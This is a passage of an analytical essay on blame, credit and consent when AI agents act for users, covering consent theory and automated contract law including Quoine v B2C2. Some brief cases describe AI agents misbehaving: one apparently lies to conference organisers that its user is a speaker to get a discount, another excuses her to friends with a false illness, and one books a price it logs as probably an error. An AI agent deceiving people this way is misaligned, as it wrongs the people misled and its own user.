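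This last result is the best reason not to treat the ratings as a measure of how much blame users deserve. A person can't become less blameworthy because a story mentions that her software has two components. At least one of the two average ratings must be wrong about what she deserves, and the experiment can't show which. The ratings are useful for predicting what a jury or the public might think, but they come from a single story about a serious crime. Everyone who read that story also knew for certain what the user had asked for, while Shambaugh's readers had to guess.

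In Köbis and colleagues' studies, people cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the method to a machine, while in Carro and Lagnado's, observers blamed the user much less when the user had set only a goal. The user in Carro and Lagnado's story may have deserved this leniency, because asking for money is innocent. But if observers are equally lenient with someone who keeps the goal vague in the hope of a dishonest result, dishonest users can reduce their blame by being vague. Bartling and Fischbacher's players were in a similar position when they handed over the unfair choice and the losers punished somebody else.

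### Credit for what an AI agent achieves

Users who are to blame for what their AI agents do badly may not deserve equal credit for what the agents do well. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who publish harmful text written by an AI model can be fully to blame for it, because they were careless. They also argued that people deserve less credit for good AI-written text than if they had written it themselves, because credit usually depends on skill and effort.

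If Matplotlib had accepted MJ Rathbun's code, the agent's user could have taken some credit for starting a project that helped scientists, but very little for making Matplotlib faster. The user had not written the code and had probably not read it. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, described the solution and measured its effect, which took him longer than writing the code would have.

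This asymmetry is awkward for the claim that an AI agent's acts are simply the user's acts. If the user wrote the article, then the user seems to have written the code too, and we should be as ready to praise the user for the code as to condemn the user for the article. A defender of the tool view can answer that people sometimes do impressive things without deserving much praise, as when a beginner hits a bullseye by luck. That is a fair answer, but it implies that authorship alone doesn't settle how much credit or blame someone deserves.

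The asymmetry mostly disappears if we look at what users do themselves. A user who tells her AI agent what it must not do, checks its work and stops it when it goes wrong deserves some credit for the good results, as a careful editor does. A user who does none of this deserves little of the credit and a good deal of the blame. Mara found a cheap flight by typing one sentence and going to bed, so she deserves little credit for it.

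## Whether an AI agent can consent for its user

To buy Mara's ticket, the AI agent had to tick a box saying that she agreed to the airline's terms. Suppose the terms are forty pages long and Mara has read none of them. They include a promise to pay a fee if she changes her flight, and permission for the airline to pass her travel history to partner companies.

Contract law governs the promise to pay. Passing on the user's travel history also requires her consent, which makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong her. If I take your bicycle, for example, I wrong you unless you have said I may take it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote about this power of consent in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996).

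When you consent to an act, someone else performs it, as when you let a friend ride your bicycle. In Mara's case, the airline passes on her travel history, so we need to ask whether anything she or her AI agent did gave the airline her permission.

### A state of mind or a message

Hurd thinks that consent is a state of mind, and that to consent to someone's act is to intend that he do it. Larry Alexander, in a paper of the same year with almost the same title, agrees that consent is a state of mind, but thinks it is a decision to give up one's objection. On either account, if you have decided that I may use your bicycle, I don't wrong you by taking it, even if you never told me. I may still deserve blame for taking it without knowing you had decided this. The view that consent is a state of mind is appealing because consent gives people control over what others do to them, and only a person's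 own will can exercise that control.

David Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), and Tom Dougherty, in *Yes Means Yes* (2015), hold that people have to communicate their consent. On this view, you can't release me from a duty by privately resolving to, just as I can't promise to help you move house by privately resolving to help. Consent changes what people can hold each other to, so both of them need to be able to know about it.

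If consent is a state of mind, the ticked box is at best evidence of it. On Hurd's account, Mara did not consent, because she had no idea that the airline wanted to pass on her travel history and so did not intend it to. She may have consented on Alexander's account, because people can give up many objections at once. If she decided, when she set up the software, to put up with whatever terms airlines usually impose, that decision may cover this airline's terms too. It doesn't matter that she was asleep when the software ticked the box, because a decision still stands while the person who made it sleeps.

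If consent is a communication, we need to know whether Mara sent the message that the airline received. On the tool view and the representative view, the tick can be her message, like a letter that her secretary signs for her. On the separate actor view, the message came only from the software. But a message that seems to come from someone isn't always that person's consent. If a prankster hangs a sign on my gate inviting people to pick my apples, passers-by who pick them are blameless, but I have not consented. An AI agent that ticks a box against its user's instructions is similar to the prankster, except that the user gave the agent the access it needed to tick the box.

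European data protection law requires elements of both views. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not show consent to cookies, the small files that track visitors, because a visitor may leave it ticked without noticing it. When Mara's AI agent clicks "accept all" to dismiss a cookie banner, either she or the agent has acted, but the click does not indicate her wishes unless she has told the agent what to choose. If she had told it to refuse all optional cookies, its clicks would express her decision.

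### Consenting in advance and consenting each time

Mara could consent in advance to whatever terms the AI agent accepts, or she could consent to each set of terms as it comes up. If the agent is to accept terms while she is asleep, she has to consent in advance.

Advance consent is ordinary. Patients consent to operations performed while they are unconscious, and most customers agree to terms they haven't read. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms she has bargained over, such as the price, and gives "blanket assent" to the rest, provided they are not unreasonable. Section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which summarises American contract law, has a similar limit. A term doesn't become part of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the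 customer would have refused to sign had she known about it.

If Mara had clicked the box herself without reading the terms, she would not have been much better informed, but she would have chosen the company. Her blanket assent would cover the terms of any company the software dealt with.

Whether a user can give informed consent through an AI agent depends on how much she has to know. If she had to know every term, hardly anyone would give informed consent online. Medical law is less strict. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The patient doesn't need to know every detail of the surgeon's technique. American research rules go further and allow "broad consent", by which people who give tissue samples agree to future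 studies that nobody has designed yet. But the researchers have to describe the types of study they may carry out, and donors can withdraw.

By this standard, Mara can consent in advance to change fees and luggage limits, because travellers know roughly what these are and what they might cost. She can't consent in the same way to a clause that lets the airline train its software on recordings of her voice, if that possibility had never occurred to her. If she instructs her agent to accept any terms, she may be legally bound by them, but we can't infer from the instruction what she is willing to allow.

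An AI agent could also make consent better informed, because it can read forty pages of terms in seconds. If Mara tells it to reject any airline that sells travel histories, and it reliably does so, she will know more about what she has agreed to than most people who click the box themselves. She would be relying on the software as clients rely on a lawyer who reads a contract for them, so she needs to know whether it reads the terms and what it will reject.

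Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that asking for consent each time can produce "superficial consent", as people tire of the requests and approve them out of habit. They would concentrate the requests on steps that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. They also say that a request that appears after a payment has gone through "records consent too late". Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 40 clearly described how the software gets access to tools, but only six clearly described the points at which someone can stop it. Some developers may have controls they haven't published.

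Approving an act afterwards isn't the same as consenting to it. If you tell me tomorrow that you don't mind that I took your bicycle, you may be forgiving me or giving up a complaint, but I still took it without your permission. Likewise, ratifying a contract later doesn't mean you consented when it was made.

### Consents that nobody else can give

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people appoint someone to make many decisions for them if they become unable to decide for themselves. The Act does not permit anyone to consent to marriage, sex or a child's adoption on another person's behalf (section 27), or to vote for them (section 29). Those exceptions do not include medical treatment, so a person can appoint someone to consent to her treatment once she no longer can.

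Marriage and voting are still personal acts when done by proxy, because the proxy only delivers a decision the person has already made. Montana allows a wedding at which both spouses are absent, if one of them lives in the state or is on active duty in the armed forces, but the spouses have chosen each other and the stand-ins only say the words. British voters can appoint someone to cast their ballot and tell that person which candidate they want. Software could deliver such a decision too, if the law allowed it, but it would be much stranger for an AI agent to choose a husband for Mara and accept him while she slept.

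Even a person's own advance consent to sex may not be valid. In *R v J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a woman could not legally consent in advance to sexual activity while unconscious. The court read the Criminal Code as requiring a person to be conscious throughout, so that she can withdraw consent at any moment. An anaesthetised patient can't withdraw consent either, but an operation doesn't depend on her taking part, and it would be much worse for her if she were awake. If a person can't consent in advance to sex while she is unconscious, she can't appoint software to consent for her then.

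Marriage is personal for a different reason. Each spouse wants, in part, to be chosen by the other. If Mara's software chose her husband, he would be wrong to think that she had chosen him, however good the match.

The main objection to delegating a vote is its effect on other people. Voters help decide how everyone will be governed, and the law protects the public from anyone who buys votes or collects them. Suppose a million people let the same company's AI agent decide how they vote. Each of them may have consented freely, but the company would have some power over everyone else without their consent.

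These reasons don't apply to an airline's terms. The airline doesn't care whether Mara personally chose to accept its luggage limits, and she can live with them even if she never thought about them. The more a consent matters because it expresses what a person wants at that moment, the less that person can leave it to software.

### Predicting what a patient would want

The most serious proposal for letting software choose for a person comes from medicine. When patients can't decide about treatment, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed the studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

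Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, then use facts such as a patient's age and sex to estimate what she would have chosen. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version that would use a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier choices.

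In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018), Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the original proposal. Suppose 80 per cent of women of Mara's age would refuse an operation. That statistic makes it likely that Mara would refuse too, but it is a fact about other women, and courts are reluctant to decide cases on such evidence alone. The personal version partly avoids the objection because it uses evidence about her. But it needs access to her private messages, which she may never have agreed to.

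A further objection applies to both versions, even if the predictions are perfect. A patient may care who decides as well as what they decide, and may prefer her sister's fallible judgement to a program's accurate prediction. More fundamentally, a prediction that someone would consent isn't her consent. If I correctly predict that you would lend me your bicycle, I still have to ask before I take it. Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and the same is true of hypothetical permission.

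Defenders of the predictor can accept this. They propose it for people nobody can ask, and a relative who guesses what an unconscious patient wants is not reporting her consent either. In both cases, the doctors' permission to treat her comes from elsewhere, such as the law or an earlier document in which she appointed the relative. The prediction helps the doctors use that permission as she would have wished.

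The developer of Mara's AI agent can't use this defence. The agent might predict with 95 per cent accuracy that she would accept the airline's terms, but she was asleep rather than in a coma, so it could have woken her or waited until breakfast to ask. If she had told it to act on its predictions, her consent would come from that instruction and would have all the limits of consent given in advance.

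### Contracts that no human has seen

Contract law is less demanding, because it mostly looks at what people appear to have agreed to. In the United States, almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999. It calls a program that acts without a person's review an *electronic agent*, and its official comments describe such a program as its user's tool. Section 14, which Minnesota enacted as the Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, contains three rules:

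- Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract with each other, although no human being knew what the programs were doing or checked the terms they arrived at.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. One way is for the individual to do something that she is free to refuse, knowing or having reason to know that it will make the electronic agent complete the deal.
- Other law determines what the terms of the contract are.

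If this Act governed Mara's purchase, she could not escape the contract merely because she was asleep. According to the Act's comments, the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that some might one day learn and act autonomously, and they left the courts to take account of this.

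A customer who orders through software may have less protection from mistakes than one who types the order herself. Section 14 has no rule for errors. Section 10 does, but mainly protects human beings who make mistakes when they deal with someone else's program. Suppose Mara types "10" instead of "1" when booking seats on the airline's website and gets no chance to correct the error. She can cancel if she tells the airline promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. If her AI agent orders the ten seats, no individual has made the error, so she has to rely on the general law of mistake. In the United States, she would usually have to show that the airline had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, and that she had not taken on the risk.

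The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024) published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can choose to adopt. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, and that person can't deny this solely because the outcome was unexpected. The law covers AI systems whose outputs vary, but according to UNCITRAL's guide, the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to suggest that these systems have a will of their own.

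Article 8, an optional provision about unexpected actions, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. If Mara's software bought ten seats and named her as the passenger in all of them, the airline should have noticed that something was wrong. If it bought ten seats under ten plausible names, Mara would probably have to pay for them in a country that had adopted article 8. In a country that had left it out, she would need some other rule, such as the law of mistake, to avoid paying even if all ten seats were in her name. According to the guide, consumer protection laws take precedence over the Model Law.

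The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced a set of rules for consumers who use digital assistants. The Institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for legislation, and its fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025. They have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. The Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or to let them opt out entirely. Under Article 22, an assistant's action may not count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

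Of the three sets of rules, these favor Mara most if her software buys ten seats. At the webinar where the Institute presented them, law professor Sophia Tang worried that they might be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. In Mara's case, for example, the airline may have turned other passengers away. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

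Confirming a purchase is also quite different from failing to object to it. A person who confirms has agreed to the purchase, but one who doesn't object may have agreed or may not have known about it. Silence can communicate consent only if the person knows that others will take it that way and has a real chance to object.

Without waiting for legislation, two companies can agree in advance to be bound by what their software does. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted written terms that the companies could sign before their software starts to trade. Each company consents, within agreed limits, to the legal effects of what its own system does, and both promise not to challenge a contract merely because no human supervised it. The draft is dated 28 May 2026, and the European Law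 Institute had not adopted it by then.

The limits depend on what the companies choose to call an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a company's AI agent has 5,000 euros to find somewhere for six people to meet, and it hires a hotel ballroom for 4,900. One proposed definition covers actions that deviate from the parameters or objectives the user has set. The booking arguably doesn't deviate from them, since six people can meet in the ballroom and it is within the budget. Another definition covers actions that it was not reasonable for the parties to expect, which fits the booking better. The companies can also choose how an unexpected outcome affects the contract. Under one option, the company is not bound by it at all. Under another, the company stays bound unless it gives prompt notice. A third lets the company object, but both companies must agree to release it, so the hotel can refuse.

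### Ether at 250 times the price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns trades that programs made at prices no sensible trader would have accepted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's software made thirteen trades, selling about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for more than 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth some 12 bitcoin. B2C2 received 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate.

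Quoine had caused the problem six days earlier, when it changed some passwords and forgot to make a matching change to the program that placed most of the standing orders on the exchange. The program could no longer get prices from elsewhere and stopped placing orders for this pair of currencies, so the existing ones gradually ran out. On 19 April, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software, meanwhile, had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used the figure of 10 bitcoin that Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written into it so that it would always have a price to use.

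Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its own terms. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts had never been valid, because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it.

In applying the law of mistake, courts normally consider what the people making a contract know. If a seller knows that a buyer has misread the price, he can't hold the buyer to the contract. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If courts considered only what people knew at the time, a company that traded by software could never lose a contract because of the other side's mistake.

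Most of the judges therefore looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so his reasons for programming it that way were the closest thing to a human decision about the price. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. They would also have counted anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trades. Otherwise, someone could discover that other people were making a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

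The trial judge had found that Boonen thought trades at 10 bitcoin were unlikely and included the figure mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2. The majority accepted this and upheld the contracts. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

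Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it unrealistic to ask what Boonen had foreseen when he wrote the program, and would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening that night. Boonen gave the answer himself when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and didn't think that people who trade through them accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 had not yet changed its position and no outsider would have lost anything.

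### Software that nobody programmed step by step

The two parts of the majority's argument apply differently to AI agents. One is that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, so they accepted what the programs did, at least within their programmed limits. This is advance consent again, and it applies to anyone who lets an AI agent make purchases. But Boonen's software had limits that he could have looked up, whereas Mara's agent has only a budget, a sentence about Lisbon and whatever it learned in training. The limits of her consent have to come from what she told it and what she could expect of it.

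Looking to the programmer's knowledge works badly for AI agents. Nobody at the company that trained Mara's model knew that she wanted a flight to Lisbon or decided what the model should pay for it. Even if the model were deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same prompt, no programmer would have chosen that answer the way Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin. The trial judge foresaw this difficulty and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

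The user's knowledge is a better candidate. The majority's rule about what people learn while the program is running refers to the person running it as well as the programmer. If Mara noticed that a hotel's website was offering suites for one euro by mistake and told her AI agent to book as many as it could, a court could apply that rule without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

A language model may also notice the mistake when no human does. Suppose that while Mara is asleep, her AI agent writes "this price is probably an error" in its log and then books the suite for one euro. Boonen's program could not have recorded anything like that. On the representative view, Mara could arguably be treated as if she had known, since German law generally looks to the representative's knowledge. On the tool view, the software has no knowledge to pass on to her, and the hotel would have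 to honour its price. Mance's test does not depend on what anyone knew at the time. Any reasonable customer who saw a suite for one euro would realise that something had gone wrong, so the hotel could cancel. Of the two approaches, his is therefore much easier to apply to AI agents, although the court did not adopt it.

Some lawyers doubt that users of such software have agreed to anything. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asks whether it stretches the idea of a user's intention too far when an AI system sets the terms using its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to a program don't show enough intent "to ground a contractual promise". This is a persuasive account of what Mara has really consented to, but as a rule for contracts it would be hard on the airline. The airline never saw her instruction and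 received an ordinary booking with her name and card number, so it can't tell whether she had been vague.

### Whether the other side has agreed

The airline has consented to deal with Mara in much the same way as she has consented to deal with it. Its managers set up a booking system and agreed in advance to sell tickets to anyone who fills in the form and pays. If both sides' software works properly, nobody at the airline has more reason to complain than if Mara had filled in the form herself.

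The position may be different when there is a human being at the other end of the transaction. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a theatre would not sell a first-night ticket to a man who had quarrelled with it, so he got a friend to buy one. When the theatre turned him away at the door, an English court held that he had no contract, because the theatre would not have sold the ticket had it known whom it was for. Sellers usually have to accept that a buyer may be acting for someone else, unless they have made clear that it matters to them who that person is.

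With AI agents, the other party often knows who the customer is but not that software is writing the messages. A hotel manager who agrees a price with "Mara" by email has a contract with Mara, because he relied on her name, and most managers would not care who typed the messages. But Amazon notified customers who used Meta's Muse that they had already agreed not to send such software. A shop with this rule has agreed to deal with customers only when they act for themselves. If it ships the goods anyway, there is probably still a sale, though the customer may have broken her agreement with the shop.

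Legislators have begun to give people a chance to refuse to deal with AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set this requirement to apply from August 2026. Someone who knows he is writing to an AI and continues has agreed to more than someone who thinks he is writing to Mara.

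The conference organisers were willing to charge speakers 150 euros, and they charged Mara that price because they believed she was one. Their consent to the lower price therefore did not cover her, whoever told the lie. Similarly, suppose Mara's friends wrote back that it was fine when the AI agent cancelled the dinner. If the agent had explained that she had to be in Lisbon, they let her off. If it had told them she was ill, they excused her only on the condition that she was ill, and she still needs to ring them.
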